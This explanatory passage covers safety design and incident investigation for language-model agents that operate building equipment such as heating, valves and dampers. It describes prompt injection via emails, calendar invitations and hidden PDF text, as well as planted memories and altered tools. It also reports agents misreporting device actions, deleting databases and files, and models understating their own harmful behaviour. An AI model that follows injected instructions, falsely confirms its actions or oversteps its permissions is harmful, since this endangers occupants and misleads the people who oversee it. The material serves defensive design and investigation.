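Suppose the agent from the earlier example needs approval to open the outdoor-air damper on a freezing day. A request that reads "Write 100 to analog output 7?" gives the operator almost no basis for a decision. A useful request would include the details below, each of which can reveal a different mistake.

| Detail | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
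| Device | Outdoor-air damper for the second-floor offices | Wrong address |
| Present value | 20 per cent open | False belief about the device |
| New value | 100 per cent open | Wrong unit or an extreme change |
| Age of the reading | Outdoor temperature of 12 °C, measured nine hours ago | Stale state |
| Source of the instruction | An email from outside the company | Prompt injection |
| Expected effect | At the current −10 °C, supply air falls to 0 °C and the fan may stop | Physical cascade |

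Software should take these details from the equipment and the tool call itself. If the model writes the approval request, an injected instruction could change the explanation as well as the command. The expected effect is the hardest detail to provide, because it requires a calculation or simulation that may be wrong.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information helps. They studied office tasks in which a request could look harmless to a reviewer who did not know about earlier steps. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied the full invoices into a file and asked to send it to the auditor. A reviewer shown only that request would see the correct recipient but might not know that the file contained the full invoices.

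Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. Each person used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
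| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging the same facts around their combined effect seemed to help further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the study was too small to confirm it. The range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

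Equipment commands can combine in the same way, as with the three heaters in the earlier circuit example. The approval request for the third heater should therefore show the total load as well as the heater's own 2 kW.

Even the best display slows people down and leads them to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 200 is harmful, or about 91 harmful requests a year. At the rates in the study, people would approve about 50 of these with the short description and 22 with the best display. With the best display, they would also refuse about seven legitimate requests a day instead of four, and spend 28 minutes a day on decisions instead of 14. People would probably be less careful in practice than in the experiment, because harmful requests would be far rarer.

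It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for commands that are dangerous, unusual or hard to reverse, and let fixed limits handle the rest. Some systems also let the person edit a request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, edit or reject requests. An operator could then reduce the damper opening from 100 to 30 per cent, and the software would check the new value before sending it.

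### Why "off" may not be safe

An emergency stop suits a saw or a robot arm, because stopping them removes the danger, but not equipment that has to keep running to protect people or property, like the stairwell fans described earlier.

| Equipment | What can happen when it is off | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in winter | Rooms become dangerously cold, and pipes freeze and burst | A local thermostat keeps the building at a modest temperature |
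| Laboratory ventilation | Hazardous fumes build up | Extract fans keep running while staff make the work safe and leave |
| Computer-room cooling | The computers overheat | Cooling continues until the computers have shut down |

The time available varies widely. If the heating stops when it is −10 °C outside, the light building in the earlier example would cool to 0 °C in about 11 hours and the heavy one in about 57. Pipes in outside walls could freeze sooner.

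A computer room can heat up in minutes. In a room with 1,000 cubic metres of air and computers that give off 100 kW, warming the air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 kilojoules, which the computers produce in 12 seconds. If all the heat stayed in the air, the temperature would rise by 5 °C a minute. Walls and metal absorb some of it, so the real rise is slower, but the cooling still has to stop last.

Keeping the last setting is another common fallback. It suits a ventilation fan that is running normally, but an inlet valve that stays open will eventually overfill its tank. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each device, and sometimes for each situation, and test it with the agent disconnected.

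### Local control and expiring commands

The best fallback is usually to return control to the thermostat or controller that ran the equipment before the agent. This handover has to be built in, because a command often stays in effect after the agent that sent it stops running.

Many BACnet outputs have 16 priority levels, and the device follows the highest-priority command present. If an agent sets a damper to 100 per cent and then crashes, its command stays in effect until someone removes it or a higher-priority command overrides it. Until then, a working controller may have no effect on the damper because its commands have lower priority.

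An expiring command solves this by ending after a set time unless the agent renews it. When it expires, software near the equipment removes it and the local controller takes over. This is different from an expiry time that stops a device from accepting a late message, because the device has already carried out the expiring command.

Suppose a planted memory makes the agent lower the heating setpoint to 10 °C in the light building. If the command expires after one hour, the rooms cool from 21 to about 18 °C before the normal schedule resumes. If it expires after two hours, they reach about 15.4 °C, below the resident's limit. A shorter command lifetime gives more protection, but brief network faults will then interrupt the agent's control more often.

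The fallback timer has to run in the controller or a nearby gateway, because a timer in the agent would be lost if the agent failed. In the Berkeley office trial, for example, the building's ordinary controls resumed control ten minutes after the program's settings stopped arriving.

Making commands expire does not protect against an agent that is still running but wrong, because the agent can keep renewing them. Software can limit how many times the agent renews a command before a person has to approve the next renewal.

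### When the agent disappears halfway through

A sequence of commands can be safe when complete but dangerous if it stops partway. Suppose an agent is switching a cooling system from its main pump to the backup. If it stops the main pump first and then loses its connection, neither pump is running. If it starts the backup first, a lost connection leaves both running, which wastes electricity but keeps the water moving.

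The order does not work in every case. An agent might heat a building's hot-water tank to 70 °C overnight to kill bacteria, intending to lower the temperature before people shower. If the agent fails at 03:00, the first person to turn on a tap may be scalded. A temperature setting that expires automatically would prevent this if the water had time to cool.

Giving each command its own expiry time can create new dangers. For example, an agent might close a tank's inlet and open its drain to empty it for cleaning. If the inlet command expires first, water may flow in while somebody is cleaning the tank. Staff should physically lock the inlet before anyone enters, whatever the agent has done.

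A safer design stores the whole sequence in the local controller. The agent sends one request to change pumps, and the controller either completes the change or returns to the main pump. When the agent reconnects, it has to read the state of the equipment before doing anything else, because its own record may end at a step the controller has since completed or reversed.

### Government guidance on people and failsafes

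The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies covers both human involvement and fallback. It states that people remain ultimately responsible for physical safety, and makes these recommendations:

- Involve operators and engineers in decisions, especially about critical operations. A system that only gives advice can use the site's existing procedure for approving changes.

- Where AI changes the control logic, use safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the equipment's state to bring in a person.
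- Provide a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control.
- Set thresholds for abandoning the AI, for example when its performance falls too low.
- Add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety and emergency procedures.

The agencies give delay as one reason to limit AI control without human involvement. But involving a person adds more delay to a control loop, so the advice works only for decisions that can wait. For faster processes, falling back to traditional automation matters more.

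The guidance also warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. It suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear.

### Could the staff run the plant by hand?

According to a widely quoted figure, 15 per cent of industrial sites could run by hand for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from the 2026 *State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (ICS stands for industrial control systems), which Jason Christopher wrote for the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training. The institute presented the findings on 10 November 2026 (SANS, 2026).

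The survey had 696 respondents. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, it asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. The answers were:

- fully capable: 15 per cent
- partially capable: 34 per cent
- did not know: 40 per cent

The largest group did not know, and the other 11 per cent presumably said no or gave another answer, so the figure does not mean that 85 per cent of sites would fail. The uncertainty is still worrying, because a fallback that nobody has tested may not work.

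Security executives in a separate survey were much more optimistic. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office computers, with 38 per cent expecting it to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 per cent temporarily on manual controls.

Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, points out that the two groups answered different questions and that SANS does not give the number of executives. Both sets of answers could be partly right, because a plant could lose its office network and still have working central controls.

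In its 2023 survey, SANS reported that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. The difference between that figure and the later 15 per cent does not show a decline, because having such a plan is easier than maintaining safe production for two days.

The 2026 answers are self-assessments. Seven technology vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The survey's questions were about cyberattacks rather than failed agents, and a plant that loses only its agent may still have its central controls and need no manual operation.

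Other answers suggest why manual operation would be difficult. Hinton reports that only 29 per cent of respondents said their organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent said theirs had never formally tested them. In addition, 68 per cent said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk. The executives required plant managers and frontline operators to attend only 58 per cent of incident exercises, while office IT security staff had to attend 83 per cent.

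## Telling the causes apart, and what has happened so far

When equipment does something wrong, its operators need to find out why, because each cause needs a different repair. Suppose an agent manages the water supply of a block of flats. At 02:10 it opens valve 7, which fills the roof tank, although the tank is already 94 per cent full, and water overflows into the flats below. The controller's only record of the event is "open valve 7, accepted", which doesn't explain why the agent opened the valve.

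That line would be the same for all five causes in the table.

| Cause | What happened before 02:10 | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovoked error | The caretaker asked the agent to water the garden, which is valve 1, and it chose valve 7 | The request, readings, tools and memory entries were all sound, and none of them called for valve 7 | A false, outdated or unauthorised input made valve 7 the expected choice |
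| Injected instruction | A stranger's email contained an order to open valve 7 | The email was in the model's input, and the valve usually stays shut in replays without it | The complete input contains no such order |
| Compromised tool | An attacker altered the level tool so that it always reports 40 per cent | The tool reported 40 per cent while the sensor was sending 94, and its code contains the alteration | The tool's results match a separate gauge, and its description and code contain nothing harmful |
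| Outdated reading | The tank was 40 per cent full at 20:00 and filled up during the evening | The only level in the model's input dates from 20:00 | The input also included a level of 94 per cent from 02:09 |
| Planted memory | Six weeks earlier, the agent saved a web page's false claim that residents want the tank topped up every night | The agent retrieved that entry on the night, and the entry came from the web page | The agent retrieved no entry about the tank, or the owner wrote the one it retrieved |

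Investigators should first check two simpler explanations. Somebody else may have sent the command through the agent's account, or the caretaker may have asked for the wrong valve.

Several causes can also act together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes that lead to an incident into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled them. In the email case, the software failed to filter the message, the message contained an instruction, and the model followed it. Each cause is likely to need a different repair, so an investigation that stops at the email may leave the other two in place.

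The same framework divides cognitive errors into four types, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. If the valve opened through an unprovoked error, the agent may have overlooked the level reading (observation), taken 94 per cent to mean the share of the tank that was empty (understanding), chosen to fill the tank when it should have waited (decision-making), or entered the wrong valve number (action execution).

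### Replaying the night

If a model sends a command to the wrong valve after a malicious email appears in its input, the email may not be the cause, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. Investigators can test this by disconnecting the valve and replaying the recorded input several times with the email and several times without it.

One replay of each kind is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on how language models explain themselves, notes that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that removing a single comma can change the result. Replacing the email with a harmless one of similar length is therefore safer than deleting it.

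Suppose the agent opens valve 7 in 14 of 20 replays with the malicious email and in 1 of 20 with the harmless one. If the malicious email never prevents an opening, the share of openings it accounts for is

(0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 93 per cent

With so few replays the true share could be noticeably lower, but the email would be the leading explanation.

Replays are much less useful for rare errors. If the agent picks the wrong valve once in 500 attempts, 20 replays have only a 4 per cent chance of reproducing the mistake, so a run of correct replays doesn't rule out a model error. The replays also need the same model version, settings and surrounding software as on the night of the incident, and an outside provider may have changed these since.

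### The minimum log

The log has to contain every record listed below, because if any one were missing, at least two possible causes of a failure would look the same.

| Record | Example from the night | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model read, with the source of each item | The caretaker's request and the stranger's email | An injected instruction from an unprovoked error |
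| Tool versions, including descriptions and code | Level tool 2.3, updated at 23:40 | An altered tool from a faulty sensor |
| The time of each measurement | 40 per cent, measured at 20:00 | An outdated reading from a false one |
| Memory entries used, with their origin and date | "Top up the tank every night", from a web page | A planted memory from the owner's own preference |
| The command sent, and who sent it | Open valve 7, sent by the agent | The agent's command from a person's |
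| The controller's reply | Accepted at 02:10:04 | A command that the controller accepted from one that it rejected |
| An independent measurement of the effect | A flow meter registers water from 02:10:09 | A valve that moved from one that only appeared to |

It is easy to lose track of who sent a command. If the agent uses the caretaker's account, the controller's record will show that the caretaker opened the valve. CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines.

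A fault in Gemini shows why the last two records matter. In September 2026, dozens of smartwatch owners reported that Gemini confirmed commands to lights, air conditioning and other devices when nothing had happened. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the same devices responded when people used a phone or smart speaker. A log that contained only Gemini's replies would have shown the failed commands as successful.

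Ezell and colleagues recommend logging each part of the agent separately, including its filters and the code that passes the model's output to the tools. Otherwise, an investigator cannot tell whether the model chose valve 7 or the software changed a 1 to a 7 on the way. They also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. For the tank, this would show whether valve 7 was already open at 02:09.

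All the devices need synchronised clocks. If the email server's clock is three minutes fast, an email that arrived at 02:09 will be stamped 02:12, and investigators may wrongly conclude that it came too late to matter. The agent and its tools should not have permission to edit the log, since an attacker who controls them could remove the evidence.

Logs also have to last long enough to include the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. In the planted-memory case, the agent read the web page six weeks before the flood, so a 30-day log would no longer contain it. Storing a copy of the source with each memory entry would solve this. Longer storage also keeps more of the residents' private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting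 incident reports and giving investigators the complete version on request.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The next morning the caretaker might ask the agent why it opened the valve, and the agent might answer that the tank was low. That answer would reasonably describe the agent's input if the reading was outdated or the tool was compromised, but the caretaker could not tell from it which had happened.

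The answer may also be wrong about the model itself. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that a model produces its explanation in a separate, later computation that takes the original answer as part of its input. This second computation may not draw on whatever drove the first. The model may instead construct a plausible reason from the fact that the valve is open, so an explanation that leaves out the email doesn't show that the email had no influence.

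Models also seem to have little special insight into their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would misuse a tool. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, understating harmful behaviour. The study tested predictions, so it is only indirect evidence of how well models explain their past actions.

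Some self-reports may prove more reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a method that looks for signs inside a model that its report and its behaviour share a cause. In a proof-of-concept experiment, the method helped distinguish faithful reports from unfaithful ones without anyone reading the reports. It requires access to the model's internals, which a building's owner rarely has.

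Reasoning that the model wrote before 02:10 is more useful than an explanation it gives the next day. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) observes that signs of unsafe behaviour often appear in an agent's reasoning before it acts. If the reasoning mentions the email, investigators have a good lead. But written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so investigators need to check the lead against the other records.

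### The public record

Public evidence about language models that control equipment falls into three groups.

| Type of evidence | Example | Physical result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on mock-ups | Hidden text in a PDF led an agent to switch on a simulated pump | None |
| Demonstrations on real devices | A calendar invitation led Gemini to open windows and switch on a boiler | Devices moved, in the researchers' own surroundings |
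| Incidents in normal use | Gemini on smartwatches confirmed commands that had no effect | Devices did not respond, with no reported injury or damage |

Google said it had fixed the smartwatch fault. Soon afterwards, some drivers found that Gemini refused to control their home devices through Android Auto, Google's in-car software (Horne, 2026, *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*). It was unclear whether the two problems had the same cause. A refusal is less risky than a false confirmation, because the user finds out at once that the command failed.

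Searches of incident databases and recent news up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a language-model agent in normal use sending a wrong command that injured someone or damaged equipment. The podcast report of a factory accident resembles the mock-up pump test too closely to count as a confirmed case.

The main source for this finding is the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm and near misses. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 109 incidents added to the database from February to April 2026. Seven involved physical systems, including a navigation system that reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, injuring seven people. Another seven involved agents and workflow tools, and all of those failures were in software.

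The next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 incidents added from May to July. Its 18 physical cases involve systems such as robotaxis, delivery robots and autonomous vessels, while its 11 cases of agents and cyber misuse involve accounts, money and computer infrastructure. Neither group's description mentions an agent controlling heating, pumps or locks.

Those two roundups cover only part of the year's additions to the AI Incident Database. By mid-November it had reached Incident 1828, about 210 entries beyond them. The later entries include a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan and an OpenAI agent that reportedly deleted most of the files in a user's home folder.

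Some incidents that sound like failures of an agent controlling a device had other causes. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a humanoid robot that thrashed about and endangered workers, and attributes this to badly tuned balancing software. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1389*, an engineer using an AI coding assistant found that he could access the cameras and microphones of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums because of a flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service.

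Agents have caused serious losses in software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task, which led to a 30-hour outage for a company that makes rental-management software. Most people couldn't stop a sequence of valve commands in nine seconds either. But equipment often has interlocks and slow actuators that a database lacks, so software losses are a poor guide to how often similar errors would cause physical damage.

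In October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen found that AI agents could reach and move industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). This finding concerns deliberate intrusion, not the failure of an agent put in charge of the equipment.

### Why the lack of reports is limited evidence

Incident databases can include only what somebody has made public. Atherton says the record covers a fraction of what happens, and warns that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the many entries from Kosovo in the later roundup came from a deliberate search of local news. The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 17,600 incidents and hazards, but it also draws on news articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that reclassifies entries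 from the AI Incident Database, so its figures are not independent confirmation.

Even developers can be slow to find or disclose problems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents involving its systems as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Internal counts can also be far higher than public ones. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which are not known to have caused harm beyond the computer systems.

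A public report may also leave out the cause. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker use a malicious email to extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues found that the public information did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions hidden in the email for the user's or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. When an agent controls equipment, the report might not mention the agent at all. A plumber who finds valve 7 open may blame the valve, and the insurer may record an ordinary flood.

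A simple calculation shows how much could go unreported. If N incidents occur and each has a chance r of appearing in public with the agent identified as the cause, the chance that none appears is

(1 − r)^N

Suppose people suspect something other than an ordinary fault in half of all incidents, trace a fifth of those to the agent, and publish a tenth of the ones they trace. Then r, the chance that an incident is publicly reported, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that 100 incidents would produce no public report.

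An explosion or a death would bring investigators and journalists, so r would be much higher. If r were 80 per cent, two such events would both escape notice only 4 per cent of the time. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that agents have not caused several major disasters, but weak evidence that they have not flooded flats or left rooms cold. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many agents have permission to operate equipment.
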